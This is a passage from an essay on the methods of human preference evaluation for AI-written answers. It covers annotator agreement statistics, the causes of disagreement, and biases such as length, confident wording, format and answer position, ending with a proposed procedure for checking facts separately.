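To find the expected disagreement, researchers pool all the annotators' choices. X and Y together put A first six times, B four times and C twice, so two of these 12 choices drawn at random would differ two thirds of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.50 / 0.67 = 0.25, the same as kappa in this case. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with more than two annotators and with missing judgements. It can also treat some disagreements as smaller than others.

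Kendall's W measures how similarly a group of annotators ranks the same items. For m annotators who rank three answers without ties, it is:

W = S / (2 × m²)

Each answer's total is the sum of the places it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. For question 4, the totals are 3 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C, and their average is 4. S is therefore 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and W is 6 / 8 = 0.75.

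W runs from 0 to 1, but random rankings give an average W of 1/m, where m is the number of annotators. With two annotators that average is 0.5, so X and Y's average W of 0.71 is only 0.21 above what random rankings would give.

### The Allen Institute for AI study

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI ran a much larger test of three-way comparisons in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They wanted to know how well human preferences can check ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that uses a language model to score AI-written research reports. The reports answered computer science questions and came from six systems, including OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit.

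The team hired five experts through Upwork, four of them with PhDs. For each question, an expert read three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. Ranking three reports compares three pairs, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs, each judged by two experts. At that pace, the 400 rankings would have taken 300 to 333 hours and cost about $10,000 at the experts' average rate of $31 an hour.

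The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs, where a verdict could be a win for either report or a tie. If each had picked at random from the 13 possible rankings, including those with ties, they would have matched on about 35%.

This figure counts it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit in such cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but the experts disagreed on 45% of the pairs, so half credit could add at most 22.5 percentage points, bringing agreement to 77.5%. Full credit would fit the reported figure, in which case the experts put 17.1% of the pairs in opposite orders and disagreed on another 27.9% only about whether there was a tie.

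Agreement also depended on which systems the researchers included:

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same experts therefore look more reliable when the choice is easier, which makes it hard to compare agreement figures from different studies. Hwang and colleagues list other studies with 68% and 84% agreement, but each compared only three systems and may have treated ties differently. In CaLMQA, a second annotator would probably have agreed with the first more often about Mixtral-8x22B, which sometimes answered in the wrong language, than about the two leading models.

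#### What overall preference can check

The benchmark agreed with the experts more closely when ranking systems than when ranking individual reports. Hwang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau-b was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Averaging over many questions cancels out some of the disagreement about individual reports.

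With only six systems, a single one can change the system-level correlation a lot. The benchmark ranked Elicit second but the experts ranked it fifth, and leaving it out raised the correlation to 0.70. The researchers had put all the reports into the same format, which may have made Elicit's reports harder to read.

Overall preference was a poor check on the benchmark's scores for single qualities. In a further test, four of the experts ranked reports on 20 questions close to their own fields and also judged specific qualities, such as whether each report covered everything they expected. The benchmark's coverage score matched their overall preference for only 25.0% of the pairs, but it matched their judgement of coverage for 58.3%. Asking about a quality directly didn't always improve the match. The score for whether the cited sources supported the claims matched overall preference for 53.3%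 of the pairs and the direct judgement for 50.0%. These percentages are rough because they come from only 60 pairs.

The experts also weighted qualities differently. One expert's rankings followed their own judgements of relevance and coverage most closely. Another's depended more on relevance and on whether claims had proper citations. Two such experts could agree about every report's strengths and weaknesses and still rank the reports differently.

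### Repeating a judgement

Two annotators may disagree because both have firm opinions, or because one made a choice they would not repeat. Researchers can ask the same annotators again to tell these cases apart.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of model-written answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. One answer in each pair used personal information about the participant and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. This figure was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). Participants were judging answers to their own questions, so not knowing what someone else wanted can't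 explain the changes.

Agreement within people puts a limit on agreement between them. Suppose p is the probability that annotator X prefers answer A to B on any given occasion, and q is the same probability for Y. If each judgement is independent, then:

average agreement with oneself − agreement with each other = (p − q)²

If two annotators each prefer A 90% of the time, each will repeat their own choice 82% of the time, and they will also agree with each other 82% of the time. All their disagreement comes from each annotator's own inconsistency. If one prefers A 90% of the time and the other only 10%, each is still 82% consistent, but they agree with each other only 18% of the time. People may remember their earlier choices, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

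In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But agreement between annotators was low, with an alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Each annotator may have had a consistent standard that others did not share. These results are only a loose guide here because alpha and average change are different measures, and judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better answer.

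Researchers could run the same check on three-way comparisons by showing annotators some of the same answers a few weeks later, in a new order. They would then count how many full rankings, and how many of the pairwise preferences they imply, stayed the same.

### Error or difference in taste

Some researchers treat disagreement as error. They assume that one answer is better and that annotators who choose the other have missed something or been careless. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) traces this approach to a 1979 method by Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene, which estimates how reliable each annotator is and uses those estimates to infer the correct label. The approach makes sense when two annotators disagree about a fact, such as whether the Nifty index started in 1995 or 1996.

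Others think much of the disagreement reflects real differences in what people want. Suppose someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one model replies in 53 words and another in 356. Annotators may differ on which reply they would rather receive without any of them being wrong, and a majority vote would hide that difference.

That example comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They studied two datasets of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where everyone called it a tie or had only a slight preference. Kappa was low in both, at 0.268 and 0.389. (The researchers used a weighted version, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.)

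The researchers then examined samples of these disagreements and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A case could have more than one cause.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, but their evidence is incomplete. They inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the annotators, and a large difference in length doesn't prove that length caused a disagreement. They also had no repeat judgements, so they couldn't tell whether someone who chose the shorter answer would choose it again.

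In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, all seven annotators chose the same story in some pairs where the difference in quality was clear. When they disagreed on other pairs, some annotators regularly favoured one kind of model. The researchers argue that careless judging would have produced random disagreement instead. But a bias, such as always preferring the longer story, could also produce a regular pattern.

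Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the language model about whether part of a report was relevant, along with the model's reasoning where available. The experts could keep their judgement, switch to the model's or call the difference subjective. They kept their own judgement only 15% to 17% of the time. They were more likely to switch on questions near their field, and more likely to call the difference subjective on questions they had written themselves. Some of the original judgements may therefore have been mistakes. However, people who know less about a topic are also easier to persuade, so a switch doesn't prove that the expert was wrong the first time.

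A third possibility is that an annotator has no real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on some political issues, people's answers at one time had little relation to their answers at another. Annotators who must choose an answer may likewise make up a preference on the spot. In existing data, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

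Repeat judgements can reveal unstable preferences, but not whether annotators understood the question in the same way. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both will be consistent, so their disagreement will look like a difference in taste, even though clearer instructions might remove it. The instruction "Rank these answers from best to worst" has the same problem, because annotators can interpret "best" differently.

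Records of how annotators read may help explain why they disagree. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who reread text tended to agree more, while longer and more circular reading paths were associated with disagreement. Annotators also tended to skip the ends of answers, especially answers they rejected. A disagreement is less likely to be a matter of taste if one annotator never reached the relevant paragraph.

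The evidence best supports a mixture of causes of disagreement. Researchers can separate some of them by checking disputed facts, repeating some judgements and asking annotators what they thought "best" meant. If a steady difference remains, reporting the split makes more sense than treating the minority as wrong.

### Agreement in CaLMQA and the physician survey

With one annotator per language, nobody can calculate inter-annotator agreement for CaLMQA. Comparing annotators across languages would not help, because they read different answers.

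Arora and colleagues explain that it was hard to find several qualified annotators for languages such as Kirundi and Fijian. That is a weaker reason for using only one annotator each for German and Hindi, which have far more speakers. At $158 per language, adding a second annotator for each of these two languages would have cost $316 in total.

The physician survey is different because its researchers could have calculated agreement but chose not to. *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* explains that the rankings were personal judgements, and participants had read that there was "no right or wrong order". Low agreement would not invalidate the results, since physicians can legitimately prefer different answers.

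But agreement would still show how opinion was divided. GPT-4's answer beat the physician's in 78.7% of rankings. This could happen if 78.7% of participants preferred GPT-4 on every question and the rest never did, or if everyone preferred GPT-4 on the same 78.7% of questions and the physician on the others. Two participants who ranked answers to the same question would agree about this pair roughly 66% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second. Only the second case would suggest that GPT-4 was worse on particular kinds of question.

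The survey also asked participants to consider accuracy, which is not only a matter of taste. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have put accuracy first and others clarity, and they recommend that future studies measure agreement. They could already measure it with their own data, because the 150 rankings covered at most 30 questions, an average of at least five per question. This gives at least 300 pairs of rankings of the same answers.

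### Agreement between coders

Agreement between coders is harder to measure when a comment can have several codes. Suppose one coder gives a CaLMQA comment the codes "structure", "simple or clear" and "complete", while another assigns only "structure" and "complete". Their agreement could be:

- 0%, if only identical sets of codes count;
- 67%, if researchers divide the number of shared codes by the number that either coder used, a measure called Jaccard similarity;
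- 92%, if each of CaLMQA's 12 categories is a separate yes-or-no decision, since the coders agree on 11 of them.

Agreement on yes-or-no decisions can be misleadingly high because most codes don't apply to most comments. If two coders each chose one code for a comment and their choices differed, they would still agree on 10 of the 12 decisions (83%).

Studies therefore need to state what they counted. *Credibility Matters* (2026), based on interviews about cryptocurrency influencers, reports 82% agreement and an alpha of 0.78 for yes-or-no decisions on 36 themes. The two figures can't describe the same decisions. The disagreement expected by chance on a yes-or-no question is at most about 50%, so 82% agreement, or 18% disagreement, allows an alpha of no more than about 0.64.

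#### Rare reasons

Kappa and alpha are also problematic for rare codes because they can be low even when coders agree on most items. Suppose two coders each apply "relevant" to 10 of 100 comments but agree on only 5 of them. Neither applies it to 85 others, so they agree on 90% of the comments. The agreement expected by chance is 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found this pattern in four sets of texts where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Coders agreed more than 85% of the time, but alpha was below 0.45.

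*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) notes that some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, when categories are unbalanced. In the example above, AC1 is 0.88. This value reflects the coders' agreement that the code is usually absent, but a study that counts reasons depends more on the comments where it is present. At least one coder applied "relevant" to 15 comments, and both applied it to five of them. Reporting this overlap alongside AC1 would help readers judge the count.

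#### People and language models as coders

Arora and colleagues report no inter-coder agreement for CaLMQA's comments, but other studies suggest how much agreement to expect. In *Why That Robot?* (2026), two people and a language model coded 100 explanations of why participants chose a robot of a particular colour. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) compared human and AI coding of the values people want AI to have. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used three language models to code written reasons for literary judgements, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used three to code 95 explanations of why people preferred an AI adviser.

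| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between a person and a model | Kappa between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why That Robot?* | 0.66 | 0.61 and 0.73 | Not reported |
| *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* | 0.49 | 0.55 | Not reported |
| *The human-authorship halo* | Varied by criterion in the same way as between models | Reported with other measures | 0.40 to 0.70, depending on the criterion |
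| *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* | No human coders | No human coders | 0.95 to 0.97 |

Broad categories are easier to agree on. In *Why That Robot?*, agreement was 0.66 for main categories and 0.60 for subcategories. CaLMQA's three groups of reasons are therefore probably more reliable than its 12 individual categories.

The very high agreement in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* calls for some caution. One of the three coding models, Claude Opus 5.5, had also written the codebook, and the models agreed less on vague praise for general quality (0.67). More importantly, models can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), which also used three models as coders, notes that such agreement shows the coding is reliable but not that it matches human judgement.

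Agreement with human coders is also an imperfect measure of quality. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five language models code teachers' messages to an AI system, using 72 codes. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, so the models did worse by the usual standard. An education expert then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the person's codes 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%.

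The models varied around this average. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's codes to those of a person 58.8% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only 37.3% of the time. For some codes, the people had agreed with one another on a definition that the expert considered too narrow. This was one expert's opinion, so it doesn't settle which coding was right, but it does show that coders can agree with one another without coding well.

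For CaLMQA, different coding would matter most for the smallest categories. "Relevant" has only three mentions, so a coder who rejected one would reduce the count by a third. Content's lead over language and format, 76 mentions to 41, is more secure. Another coder would have to move at least 18 mentions from the first group to the second to reverse it. The 10 mentions of a better explanation or useful examples are easy to confuse with clarity, but moving all of them would not be enough.

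## Why the preferred answer may not be the better one

Annotators can agree with one another and all be wrong. For example, three annotators might all rank an answer first because it is well organised, without knowing that it gives the wrong year for the start of the Nifty index.

Adding annotators helps to average out their disagreements, but it doesn't remove a shared bias towards features that don't make an answer better for the person who asked. Suppose two models are equally good, but headings lead annotators to choose one of them 60% of the time. With 100 independent judgements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and a cautious researcher might attribute the lead to chance. With 10,000, it runs from 59% to 61%, which makes the wrong conclusion, that this model is better, look more certain.

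### Length

Of the 143 reasons that CaLMQA's annotators gave for first places, 63 praised an answer for being complete or detailed and only 9 for being succinct. GPT-4-Turbo won most often and also wrote the longest answers, averaging 177 tokens more than Claude-3-Opus's. The gap is similar without answers that are repetitive or in the wrong language, with averages of 469 tokens for GPT-4-Turbo, 302 for Claude-3-Opus and 255 for Mixtral-8x22B. These lengths are averages over the whole dataset, so the gaps may differ in the five languages that people judged.

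Annotators who praised an answer for completeness may sometimes have been responding to its length. The German annotator called GPT-4-Turbo's answer about the earth's core complete partly because it included the temperature of the sun's surface. The annotator noticed that this went beyond the question but liked the extra information.

Length is unlikely to explain everything, though. Completeness or detail accounts for 40 of the 82 reasons in favour of GPT-4-Turbo (49%) and 21 of the 52 in favour of Claude-3-Opus (40%), whose answers were usually much shorter. A longer answer can also contain more of what the question asked for, such as six reasons why children drop out of school instead of four.

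*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) tested the effect of length by having GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Six versions were about 100 words long: one correct, three with factual errors of varying severity, and two with the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. The other six had the same kinds of fault but were only about 50 words long. Length was therefore independent of the type of fault, whereas in the study of lawyers described earlier, the better answer was nearly always the longer one.

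On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers made 5,280 pairwise comparisons of the versions. When they chose a winner, they picked the longer answer 57.1% of the time. Twenty experts with master's degrees judged a sample of 200 pairs and chose the longer answer 51.9% of the time.

The experts may have cared more about length than that figure suggests. Wu and Aji also calculated Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. Halving an answer's length lowered its rating by an average of 93 points with the crowd workers and 154 with the experts. The expert ratings are rough, since each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because level of detail was one of the criteria and a 50-word answer has less room for it.

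Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that people rated longer answers from early chatbots more highly, but only until repetition became a problem.

#### Matching or adjusting for length

The simplest remedy is to ask every model for about 300 words. The rankings would then show which model writes the best answer at that length, but that may not be what researchers want to know. People seldom specify a length, so Arora and colleagues didn't either, and the rankings would no longer reward a model for judging how much to write.

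Researchers can instead leave the answers alone and adjust the results with a statistical model, such as this extension of Bradley–Terry:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (length of A − length of B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing, and the strengths are on the same scale. Researchers estimate β, the advantage that goes with each extra token, from the data.

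For example, suppose GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude-3-Opus 60% of the time, or 1.5 wins for every loss, and each extra 100 tokens multiplies a model's odds of winning by 1.2. GPT-4-Turbo's 177 extra tokens multiply its odds by 1.38. Without the extra length, its odds would be 1.09 to 1, a win rate of 52%.

This adjustment treats all the extra tokens as padding. If GPT-4-Turbo wrote more because it explained two more causes, the adjustment removes the credit for them. It also fails if one model's answers are always longer by about the same amount, because the data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the model.

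A better test would vary length and content separately. Researchers could prepare four versions of an answer, covering either four causes or six, in either 200 words or 400. If annotators preferred the 400-word version to the 200-word version covering the same causes, the extra length would account for the preference. It would be hard to lengthen an answer without adding anything useful, though, because examples and background can also help a reader.

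### Factual errors that annotators miss

The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study rated a long answer with several major factual errors above a short answer with none:

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
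| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Some of the major errors were absurd, such as one answer's advice to deal with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and doing "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga. Even so, the ratings imply that crowd workers would choose a correct answer over an equally long one with major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for experts. If the correct answer were half as long, these figures would fall to 42% and 69%.

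Wu and Aji conclude that people rate factually wrong answers above short or ungrammatical ones, but their evidence on grammar is weak. Crowd workers rated answers with major factual errors only ten points above answers with grammar mistakes, and experts rated answers with grammar mistakes well above those with several factual errors, whether minor or major.

The crowd workers could submit a choice after 20 seconds. CaLMQA's annotators worked far more slowly and judged the facts first, so they probably missed less.

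#### Confident wording

An answer's tone can also affect whether people notice its errors. Hosking and colleagues told five models from 2023 to answer in different styles, for example cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

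| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' sample had only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance. The instructions also affected length as well as tone, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

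The crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to look for several kinds of error in two texts. Because the pay allowed so little time for checking, the instruction probably had little effect.

#### Missing errors or not minding them

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts and a different group rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The raters had not been asked to look for errors, so they may have missed them rather than noticed them and not minded.

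More recently, Jahan and colleagues used automatic tools to score a much larger collection, about 5,000 pairs of answers, on nine qualities, then estimated how much each quality contributed to people's preferences. Factuality again had a low weight, 0.05, compared with 0.59 for coherence and 0.41 for completeness. Most of the preferences came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where few readers check a claim before they vote. Errors by the fact-checking tool would also lower factuality's estimated weight. Relevance had a negative weight (−0.31), which suggests that the nine qualities overlap too much for their weights to be taken literally.

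Kamoda and colleagues, by contrast, found that factuality was the most predictive aspect when annotators had ten web pages per question to check against. One explanation for both results is that people care about errors but often don't find them.

#### Scoring accuracy separately

Wu and Aji tried to solve the problem by asking for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Crowd workers still rated the long answer with major errors higher for accuracy than the short correct one, at 1030 to 963. Experts rated the short correct answer higher, at 1040 to 963.

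But the experts didn't rate the three qualities fully independently either. They rated the long correct answer 140 points higher for accuracy than the short correct one, although neither contained a factual error. They also rated the answer with major factual errors 99 points lower for language than the correct answer of the same length.

Hosking and colleagues found the same problem when they sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different request. The swap made the answer irrelevant but didn't make its facts less accurate, yet annotators reported more factual errors in it. They may have decided that the answer was bad and then judged everything about it more harshly.

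CaLMQA's accuracy judgements are hard to check. The Fijian annotator found no major factual problem in any of the 60 Fijian answers, while the Kirundi annotator found one in 39 of 60. The models may have known more about Fiji than Burundi, or one annotator may have been stricter or better informed. Having a second person check the same claims could help explain the difference.

### Format and signs of machine authorship

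The German annotator in CaLMQA who thought that lists looked artificial also objected to asterisks. These were probably Markdown, which most chatbots display as bold text. If the labelling program showed the asterisks instead, annotators were judging a layout that ordinary users would not see.

Annotators described 15 of GPT-4-Turbo's answers as artificial, compared with 9 of Claude-3-Opus's and 36 of Mixtral-8x22B's. GPT-4-Turbo still won most often. But all the answers came from AI, so CaLMQA can't show whether people prefer text they believe a person wrote.

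Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* that readers' preferences may depend on whether they can tell human text from machine text. Their 19 annotators, all with experience in language research, identified human writing correctly 87.6% of the time on average. Bullet points and Markdown were among the features that helped them recognize machine text. Ten annotators then chose which text they preferred, and picked the human one about half the time.

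Annotators usually preferred human writing where they could recognise it. In Russian news, for example, the annotator who identified every text correctly favoured the human articles, while the two less accurate annotators favoured the machine's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are biased towards writing by other people. Alternatively, human writing may have been easier to recognise where it was better. Annotators found the human essays more coherent and sincere, which would be a good reason to prefer them whoever wrote them.

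*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) paired AI answers with real ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. The study asked 100 people which answer seemed more human and which they would like or endorse. Among the 134 pairs with unedited AI answers, the AI answer seemed more human in only 6.7% but was preferred in 60.4%. So in at least 53.7% of these pairs, people preferred the answer that seemed less human.

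This is evidence against a general preference for human-seeming text, but authorship may still have had some effect. The AI answers might have won by more if they had seemed human. Zhang and colleagues also note that asking both questions on the same screen may have influenced the answers. A cleaner test would be to show everyone the same text and tell half of them that a person wrote it.

Researchers comparing models can at least display the answers as users would see them. Converting everything to plain text would go further, but it would also remove formatting that helps readers, such as the numbered steps in a recipe.

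Another option is to tell the models to avoid formulaic writing. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the annotators' accuracy at spotting human text fell only to 72.5%, which means that many signs of machine authorship remained. The instructions also change what the models write, so the rankings no longer describe their usual answers.

### Position on the screen

Three answers can appear in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Each model comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two. CaLMQA randomizes the order for each question, so position favors no model on average.

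When answers are shown in random order, the models rarely appear equally often in each position. Over 100 questions, a model will usually appear first between 24 and 43 times. If being first adds 10 percentage points to a model's chance of winning, taken equally from the other two, a model that appears first 43 times would gain about 1.5 points in its overall win rate. The usual standard error already allows for this noise.

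Showing the answers in random order stops position from favouring any one model, but position can still make the best model look less dominant. Suppose an annotator ranks carefully on 80% of the questions and keeps the on-screen order for the rest. A model that wins 60% of the careful rankings will win only a third of the others, so its overall share will be about 55%.

Researchers can reduce the noise by showing the three models' answers in each of the six possible orders equally often. Three orders (ABC, BCA and CAB) are enough to put every model in every place, but A then comes before B in two of the three. With all six, each model comes before each of the others half the time, though careless rankings still pull the shares towards one third.

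The evidence on whether answer order affects people's choices is weak and comes mostly from comparisons of two answers. Wu and Aji's crowd workers saw every pair in both orders. They chose the first answer 45.9% of the time and the second 44.8%, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.4 if the choices were independent). The experts chose the first answer 35.5% of the time and the second 44.5%, but with 200 comparisons this difference could also be chance (p ≈ 0.2).

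These results come from pairs, which have no middle position, so they don't show what happens with three answers. The first answer might set the standard for the others, or the last might do better because it is fresh in the annotator's memory. A tired annotator might also read the last one less carefully. People chose the last item most often in the stockings experiment, but choosing stockings is very different from reading three long answers.

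CaLMQA's annotators refer to "Answer 1", "Answer 2" and "Answer 3" in their comments, so the full records should show how often each position won. With only 100 rankings, anywhere from about 24 to 43 wins for a position would be consistent with chance.

### How biases affect the stated reasons

A biased choice can still come with a sensible reason, as the work on choice blindness suggests. Each bias is likely to add to different categories in CaLMQA's codebook:

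| What influenced the annotator | What the annotator might write | Group in CaLMQA |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Complete" or "detailed" | Content |
| Confident wording | "Factual" or "no issues" | Factuality and relevance |
| Headings and lists | "Well structured" or "clear" | Language and format |
| Seeming human | "Natural" or "fluent" | Language and format |
| Position | Almost anything | Any |

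These links are plausible guesses. Researchers could test them by changing one feature of an answer at a time and coding the reasons people then give. If adding headings led to more comments calling the answer complete, the content category would partly be measuring format.

When annotators miss an error, they leave no comment about it to code. Suppose 25 of 100 winning answers contain a factual error and annotators notice one error in ten, roughly the rate for assertive answers in Hosking and colleagues' study. They would notice only two or three of the errors, so their comments would look much the same as if nearly all the winners had been accurate. Some might praise a wrong answer for having no issues.

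Annotators found factual problems in 112 of CaLMQA's 300 answers. But even when annotators notice errors, they may not mention accuracy in their reasons for ranking an answer first, because the answers don't always differ in accuracy. A low count for factuality therefore doesn't show that the answers were accurate.

### Adding a separate fact-check

Researchers can find out by having other people check the facts. One way to do this alongside a three-way comparison would be:

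1. Have annotators rank the answers and explain their rankings as usual.
2. Split each answer into single claims, such as "The Nifty index started in 1996", and rewrite them in plain, neutral sentences.
3. Mix the claims from all three answers and give them to checkers who don't know which model made them or which answer won.
4. Have the checkers mark each claim as true, false or unverified, give a source, and say whether an error is serious.
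5. Give a sample of the claims to a second checker to measure agreement.
6. Compare the results with the rankings and count how often the winner had more serious errors than the runner-up.

Rewriting the claims removes the tone and layout that might influence a checker. It can also remove an important qualifier such as "probably", so someone should compare the rewritten claims with the original text.

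Researchers could then show the errors to half the annotators and ask everyone to rank the answers again. If those who saw the errors changed their rankings much more often than the others, the original rankings had depended partly on annotators missing the errors.

The main drawback of checking every claim is the time it takes. If each of CaLMQA's 300 answers contained 15 claims and each claim took two minutes to check, checking them all would take 150 hours, at least twice as long as the whole original evaluation. Checking the answers to a random 20 of the 100 questions would take 30 hours and still give a rough error rate for each model.

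Short answers make fewer claims, so a count of errors favours them. Researchers should therefore also report the share of claims that are false. Neither figure measures what an answer left out. Some questions, such as how Burundians buried their kings, may have no reliable written source, so checkers would have to ask people who know. They should separately count any claims they can't settle, because treating those as true would reward a model for inventing details nobody can check.
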